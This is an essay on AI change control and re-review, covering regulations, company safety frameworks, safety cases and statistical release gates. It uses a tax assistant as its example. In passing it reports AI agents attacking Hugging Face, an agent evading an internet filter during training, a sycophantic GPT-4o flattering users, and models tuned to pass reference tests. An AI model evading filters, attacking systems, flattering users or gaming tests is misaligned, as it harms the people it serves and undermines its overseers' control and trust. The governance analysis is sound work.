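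New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and both laws are triggered by a new or substantially modified frontier model. The biggest practical difference is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York but normally have 15 days in California.

### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has the widest change clause of the three. It applies to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold without safeguards that OpenAI has already assessed. This can include:

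- a new frontier model;
- an agent that is much more capable than earlier ones, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a small update that unexpectedly makes a model much more capable;
- a change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

OpenAI then has to produce a new report on capabilities and, if the model reaches a threshold, one on safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the reports, and the company's leaders decide. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios.

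Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The reason for this rule, as in the Code of Practice, is that a change may undermine the earlier justification. But a version that became less honest without becoming more capable might not require a new assessment.

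Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods) of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The six-month limit was a sensible protection against many small changes. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, replaced these triggers with risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how the model alters the last report's analysis. Regular reports can pick up gradual change without anyone classifying each edit, but a harmful edit could be live for months before the next report.

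### Restarting after the 2026 pauses

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, and neither had a restart procedure like the one for the 737 MAX. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past an internet filter during training, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

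That condition requires safeguards, but it leaves the judgement to OpenAI and includes no test result that an outsider could check. By contrast, airlines had to meet the FAA's written conditions for the 737 MAX whether or not Boeing was confident.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its scaling policy would not necessarily have required it to stop. Semafor reported in February that version 3.0 of the policy had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would now continue development if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

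### Which changes the rules reach

| Rule | New or retrained weights | Prompts, tools and settings | Who first decides whether a change counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk test | Yes, if unplanned and compliance or purpose changes | Yes, on the same terms | The company making the change |
| EU one-third guideline | Only above the computation threshold | No | The company modifying the model |
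| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the case for acceptable risk no longer holds | Yes, on the same terms | The developer |
| FDA device rules | Yes, unless an authorised plan covers the change | Yes, on the same terms | The manufacturer |
| SB 53 and RAISE | If "substantially modified" | Unclear | The developer |
| OpenAI | Yes, for a new model or a large gain in capability | Yes, if earlier reports no longer apply | OpenAI |
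| Google DeepMind | Yes, for new capabilities or a material gain | Only if they produce such a gain | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic | Yes, for a significantly more capable model | Mainly through periodic reports | Anthropic |

Even the rules that apply to changes in prompts and tools cover only some kinds of harm. When xAI restored old instructions to Grok in July 2025, the change probably would not have triggered any of the AI rules in the table, even if all had been in force. A chatbot on a social network is not a high-risk system under the EU Act, and the change used no training computation. Praise for Hitler is not a catastrophic risk under California's definition. Signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, so xAI might have had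 to consider extremist posts, but only if it judged the risk to be systemic.

Anthropic's lower default for reasoning effort in Claude Code would not have counted either. It made the product worse but not more dangerous, and of the rules in the table, only the EU's high-risk requirements and the FDA's rules cover how well a system does its job.

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is the closest case. Further training changed how the model tended to behave, and a model that flatters people into acting on impulse might count as manipulative. But the Code requires an update only when the developer has reasonable grounds to think that its earlier explanation no longer holds, and OpenAI had little evidence beyond its testers' unease.

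## Choosing the changes that trigger re-review

OpenAI's testers could only voice their unease about GPT-4o, because no rule obliged the company to act on it. A trigger is a rule of that sort. It is a condition, fixed in advance, that makes re-review compulsory even if nobody suspects a problem. The accountancy firm could choose from five kinds for its tax assistant:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
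|---|---|---|
| A named component changed | Edits to the prompt, tools, weights or settings, before clients see them | A supplier's unannounced edits, and components that nobody listed |
| Behaviour moved | Changes from any source, announced or not | Behaviour the probes don't touch, and a new tool the assistant hasn't used yet |
| Capability rose | New skills that could do serious damage | Harm that needs no new skill, such as flattery |
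| The use changed | An unchanged assistant doing a job that nobody reviewed | New faults in the job it already had |
| Time passed | Slow drift, outdated tests and changes in tax law | Anything that goes wrong between two dates |

Software can enforce the component trigger by comparing the live configuration with the reviewed baseline. This trigger goes off far more often than the others, though, because it also responds to harmless edits, which are the majority. It also depends on a complete list of components. The instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler came in through code that a list of prompts would have left out.

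Developers' frameworks rely heavily on capability as a trigger for re-review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a score of only 10% for evaluation frequency to a commitment worded like Google DeepMind's. By the time a company notices a jump in capability, the jump may be too large for the safeguards it has prepared. Capability can also rise without any change to the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better prompting and surrounding software may later get more out of the same weights.

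A change in how people use the system is the hardest to notice because it doesn't show up in the configuration. If clients start asking the tax assistant whether to divorce before or after April, the firm will find out only by reading a sample of conversations.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop about models that estimate the risk from AI systems. Participants could not agree how often to update such a model, but they generally agreed that a fixed schedule should not be the only trigger. A fixed schedule produces too few updates when things change quickly and unnecessary ones when they don't. Participants preferred updates triggered by events, such as a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption. The same reasoning applies to product approval, but a maximum interval between reviews is still useful because it works even when nobody has noticed anything.

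Exemptions like those in the EU Code of Practice can remove that benefit. When OpenAI checks a model every six months, it considers an update to the model's report unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A model that had become more flattering but no more capable could therefore pass the check without an updated report.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for providers that combine three of these triggers and attach a different duty to each:

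| Trigger | Examples | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous capability appears | Re-evaluate the model fully under the EU AI Act, and possibly reconsider who counts as its provider |
| Drift | Replies to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, or follow a required format more or less often | Update the documentation |
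| Component | The provider edits a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool list, computation budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the edit within a fixed period |

Small edits carry only a small duty under this scheme, so providers have less reason to hide them. The scheme can't be applied yet, because Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as purely illustrative and the paper doesn't state any numbers. A regulator would have to decide how much a system's refusals may change before it needs a full re-evaluation.

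Abraham and Bucknall raise several objections to their own scheme. Someone still has to choose which behaviours matter and calibrate the thresholds. Providers might tune their models to the reference prompts while behaviour drifts elsewhere, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Changing the prompts regularly, or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, would reduce this problem but not end it. The scheme also suits open-weight models poorly, because the company that modifies such a model is often not the one that released it. They expect providers to resist the scheme because it would raise providers' costs, increase their exposure to audits and limit their freedom to adjust a live system.

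The duties also fit some past failures badly. The sycophantic GPT-4o did not gain an obvious dangerous capability, so unless its refusals had also changed, it would have set off only the drift trigger, and OpenAI would only have had to update its documentation. An agent that gains a write tool would need only a log entry. In both cases, somebody should have to decide whether the changed system may stay in use. The proposal suits disclosure better than re-review, and it has no trigger for a new use or the passage of time.

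### "It passed every test"

An engineer at the accountancy firm who finds re-review slow could argue against it like this:

1. The last review approved the assistant because it had certain properties.
2. The regression suite tests all of those properties.
3. The changed assistant passes every test.
4. An assistant that passes the test for a property has that property.
5. So the changed assistant still has everything the reviewers approved, and a new review would add nothing.

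The conclusion follows from the premises. The claim that a pass proves the property is only roughly true, but the firm can make it more accurate by running more tests.

This argument is weak because it assumes that the suite covers everything the reviewers approved. They approved the tax assistant partly because it could not alter a client's records, which questions about tax don't test. They also relied on it to warn about penalties, and the suite might not test that either. Large developers have the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on long tasks and then let staff use on a limited basis. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and made its tests more complete by building new evaluations from the failures people had noticed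 while using the model.

The argument holds for some changes. If an edit can affect only the format of replies, and a program checks the format of every reply, a reviewer has little to add. But the engineer has to show that the edit is that narrow, and can't do so from the test results alone.

### "Any change voids the approval"

A strict colleague could argue the opposite:

1. The reviewers approved one exact configuration.
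2. Any edit produces a different configuration.
3. Approval of one configuration is no evidence about another.
4. So every edit voids the approval.

The first two premises are true by the definition of a reviewed baseline, but the claim that approval is no evidence about a different configuration is too strong. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a company can often reuse its task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about the unchanged parts of a workflow. It needs new evidence for claims about the model's output once the tested version changes materially. The strict colleague is right, as the paper also stresses, that evidence about an earlier model does not apply to its successor by default and that somebody has to give a reason why it should.

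The strict rule is very burdensome in practice. If the firm makes five edits a week and each review takes two working days, reviews take 500 working days a year, more than two full-time jobs. Reviewers with that workload would probably start approving edits without reading them. Their colleagues would have good reason to bundle ten edits into one, describe an edit as a correction, or delay fixing a privacy leak. The approval would also lapse whenever the supplier adjusted its router, usually without the firm knowing.

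The firm can't solve the problem by banning edits. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out that a system that never changes gradually becomes out of date. For example, a tax assistant left unchanged since March would give wrong answers once the next budget changed the tax rules.

### Approved limits

Reviewers can instead approve a range of configurations and leave people free to make changes within it. A predetermined change plan for a medical device works this way. Ferrario and Hatherley draw the same line between change inside an assessed "envelope" and change that somebody has to escalate. The firm's limits might be:

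- Staff may reword the system prompt, but not its instructions on penalties, privacy or refusals.
- Tools may read client files but not alter or send anything.
- Scores in every risk category must stay within a set margin of the reviewed baseline.
- The assistant may answer questions about income tax and payroll, but not inheritance planning.
- The approval expires after a year.

An edit inside the limits needs no re-review, but it still has to pass the release gate, and the firm has to log it. Users may also need to hear about it, because they learn from experience when they can trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading even if average quality goes up. Ferrario and Hatherley call it "update opacity" when users can't tell why the same input now gets a different answer. Announcing every edit would bury the important ones, so they suggest telling a group about a change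 only when it matters for how that group relies on the system. A tax partner would hear that the assistant now gives shorter answers about deductions, but not that an engineer had updated a software library. It is unclear how well busy people would take in even these notices.

People who write limits, like people who write test suites, can't think of everything, so a change that fits none of the lines on the list should count as outside the limits. The reviewers should draft the limits, because the people who want to make changes have an incentive to draft them broadly. With these two precautions, approved limits are the best of the three positions. They spare the firm most of the 500 days, and anyone can check the engineer's weak premise by going through the reasons for approval and seeing whether each has a limit or a test attached.

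### What silence from an alarm is worth

Sometimes a change falls inside the limits and sets off no alarm, and the firm still wonders whether to review it. Say 10% of changes are harmful, and the firm's automatic checks raise an alarm for 60% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 changes:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 45 | 105 | 57% |
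| Silence | 40 | 855 | 895 | 4.5% |

An alarm raises the risk that a change is harmful from 10% to 57%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 4.5%. If a harmful release costs 50 times as much as a review that would catch it, then reviewing the 895 changes that raised no alarm costs 895 units and prevents 40 harmful releases, which would have cost 40 × 50 = 2,000 units, so these changes are still worth reviewing.

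More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of changes that are harmful, $s$ the share of those that set off the alarm, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The risk that remains after silence is

$$q=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If a harmful release costs $L$ reviews, and a review catches a share $r$ of the harmful changes that the alarm missed, review pays when $q\,r\,L>1$. Each row below alters one number in the example:

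| Altered number | Risk after silence | Harm prevented per review (cost of a review = 1) | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 2.2 | Yes |
| Only 2% of changes are harmful | 0.9% | 0.4 | No |
| The alarm catches 90% of harmful changes | 1.2% | 0.6 | No |
| A harmful release costs only 20 reviews | 4.5% | 0.9 | No |
| A review catches a third of what the alarm missed | 4.5% | 0.7 | No |

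The false-alarm rate has little effect on the risk when there is no alarm. Tripling the rate from 5% to 15% raises that risk only to 5.0%, but it lowers the risk after an alarm from 57% to 31%.

The most doubtful figure is $r$, the share that a review catches. Reviewers who rely on the same test results that the alarm is based on will tend to miss the same faults, so $r$ could be close to zero. For the review to be worthwhile, they have to look at something else, such as the training data or unscripted conversations.

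These rates are invented, so the firm would have to estimate its own. It could start by counting past changes it rolled back, though this misses undiscovered harm. It should also make a separate estimate for each kind of change. Suppose 1% of wording edits and 20% of new model versions are harmful, and the other numbers stay as in the example. If there is no alarm, the chance that the change is harmful is 0.4% for an edit and 9.5% for a new version. Review is then worth its cost for new versions but not for wording edits. However, if an edit could cause a data leak that costs as much as 1,000 reviews, reviewing the edit is worthwhile too.

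### Small losses that add up

A gate that compares each release with the one before it can let a system get steadily worse. If the gate allows a loss of one point, and ten releases each lose half a point, all ten pass and the assistant ends up five points worse. A gate that compares each release with the reviewed baseline stops the third, which is 1.5 points down. (This assumes exact scores. With noisy ones, the firm might stop a release sooner or later.)

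Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for a program that classifies patients as ill or healthy. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points.

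In one simulation, a manufacturer repeatedly proposed updates that lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised another by 1.25, swapping the measures each time. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that tested each update only against the last approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values.

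Testing only against the original version has a different flaw. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that compared updates only with the original did about as badly as approving everything, presumably because a version could lose most of its gains and still match the original. Feng and colleagues had better results with two policies that required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. These policies controlled bio-creep. In the alternating simulation, however, the policy that used only the last version performed slightly better on average because it required weaker evidence for each approval.

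Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. One of the stricter policies therefore sets an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses some of the budget, and the manufacturer gets it back when the test drops out of the window. Without a window, the budget would eventually run out, and the policy would approve almost nothing.

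*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that this kind of guarantee holds only if the data distribution stays the same. Tax questions differ between January and July, so the firm should run the old and new versions on the same current questions.

The firm could compare each release with the reviewed baseline and with the best version it has approved since. The reviewed baseline should change only after a full re-review. If passing the gate were enough to change it, the firm would again be comparing each version with the last, a fault the nuclear industry's dose rule shares.

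### Thresholds that need a safety analysis

A nuclear operator can apply 10 CFR 50.59 because it can compare a change with its safety report. The accountancy firm has a set of test scores and perhaps an email approving the launch. If nobody has estimated a risk, the firm can't tell whether a change has increased it more than minimally.

Even a good estimate may not be enough. Nuclear engineers can apply their guide's limit, a doubling in the likelihood of a malfunction, because they have records of many similar pumps and valves. If the tax assistant leaks client data in one reply out of 1,000, the firm would need about 23,500 test cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, by the sample-size formula for separate samples, and it would need them again after the next edit.

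*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why engineering practice doesn't carry over directly to AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list every hazard at the design stage. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. A model's behaviour also depends on prompts, documents and tools, so nobody can establish its safety apart from the system around it. The chemical industry's exemption for a replacement in kind also has no good equivalent, because no specification covers everything a language model should do.

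The practice of comparing a change with the reasons for the earlier approval does transfer, provided that somebody has written the reasons down. One way to do so is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The tax assistant's might begin like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Changes that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't alter a client's records | The tool list | A tool that can write or send |
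| It warns clients about penalties | 300 test questions about risky schemes | New weights, or a prompt line about length or tone |
| It keeps clients' data separate | Privacy tests and a check of the access rules | A new retrieval system or a memory feature |

The column of changes is the useful part for re-review. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly recommends recording each assumption behind a risk estimate with its evidence and a confidence level, so that people can see which assumptions new information may have overturned. OpenAI also commits to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold.

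A safety case goes out of date when the system changes, so several groups have worked on ways to keep one current. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the existing work on frontier AI for its foundations, and wants safety cases to follow a system through its whole life, as established safety engineering does. Lee and colleagues offer a reusable outline for updates. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and four things support it:

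- The company followed its change-control procedure.
- Safety tests found no statistically significant decline compared with the previous version or another reference system.
- Measurements of live behaviour are within limits that the company set in advance.
- Records show that somebody revalidated and approved the updated case.

As written, this outline would let through declines that the tests were too small to detect, and comparing each update with the previous version allows bio-creep. Both faults are easy to fix with material from the same paper. The update outline could adopt the non-inferiority margin that Lee and colleagues use in their outline for systems without agreed right answers, and it could use the reviewed baseline as the other reference system. Their case study, a system for assessing government tenders, applies that other outline, so it doesn't show how well the update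 outline works in practice.

They also describe earlier work on "dynamic" safety cases, in which software links each claim to a live measurement and flags the claim when the measurement crosses a limit. The firm would quickly learn that its claim about penalty warnings was in doubt. A person would still have to decide what to do, and the software would never flag a claim that lacked a good measurement.

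Safety cases for AI are at an early stage even at the largest companies. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Seven weeks is a short time to develop a rigorous method, so these early safety cases are probably closer to the initial guidelines than to the full safety cases OpenAI aspires to.

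### Four changes to the tax assistant

With its limits and a short safety case in place, the firm can sort most changes quickly:

| Change | Does it need re-review? | What the firm retests | Who approves the return to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt | Only if it could weaken a reason for approval | The regression suite, plus extra cases on any claim the line might affect | The product manager, or the head of tax after a re-review |
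| A new tool | Yes, if it can write, send or pay; otherwise only if it reaches data outside the limits | Whole tasks with the tool switched on, including failed calls and malicious instructions in documents | The head of tax for any tool that needs re-review |
| Refreshed weights | Yes | Every claim about the assistant's replies, with unscripted testing | The head of tax |
| New serving software | Only if the replies differ from the reviewed baseline by more than random variation | A change detector, very long and very short requests, and busy periods | The engineering lead, or the head of tax if the replies differ |

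The prompt line is the hardest to classify. "Greet the client by name" is probably harmless. "Keep answers under 100 words" could remove the penalty warnings, even though it looks just as harmless, so it needs a re-review limited to the claim about those warnings.

Whether a tool change triggers re-review should depend on what it allows the assistant to do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, while a change to a robot's physical authority or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. Giving an assistant permission to file tax returns is comparable to expanding a robot's physical authority. A perfect score on the old questions doesn't show that the assistant can file safely, since the old assistant could not file anything.

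Refreshed weights need re-review mainly because nobody can tell what changed by reading them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, the opacity of the change and the breadth of the approved use. The opacity of new weights is therefore a reason for more retesting, but the firm can save much of the work by reusing its questions and marking schemes. If it did the fine-tuning itself, it can also read the training data.

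Relying on tests makes the most sense for new serving software, because it isn't meant to change the replies. Anthropic's faults in 2025 are the reason to test unusual requests and busy periods as well as ordinary questions. If the supplier changes the software without notice, the firm's change detector has to trigger the re-review.

An engineer who did not propose the change should decide which row it belongs in, and send it for re-review if in doubt. The head of tax could check a few of these decisions each month. Large developers use more layers of review. At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and before it moves from there to the public. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

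A system approved to return can start with limited access. OpenAI restored only limited staff access to its long-running model, even after adding monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and giving users more control. The head of tax could likewise let the assistant prepare returns for a month while a member of staff files each one. She should write down in advance what would end the trial early, and keep the old configuration ready.

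When a supplier refreshes a model's weights, it may shut down the old snapshot. If the new one then fails its re-review, the firm has no approved version to go back to and must switch the assistant off. The firm should therefore start the re-review as soon as the supplier announces the shutdown date.
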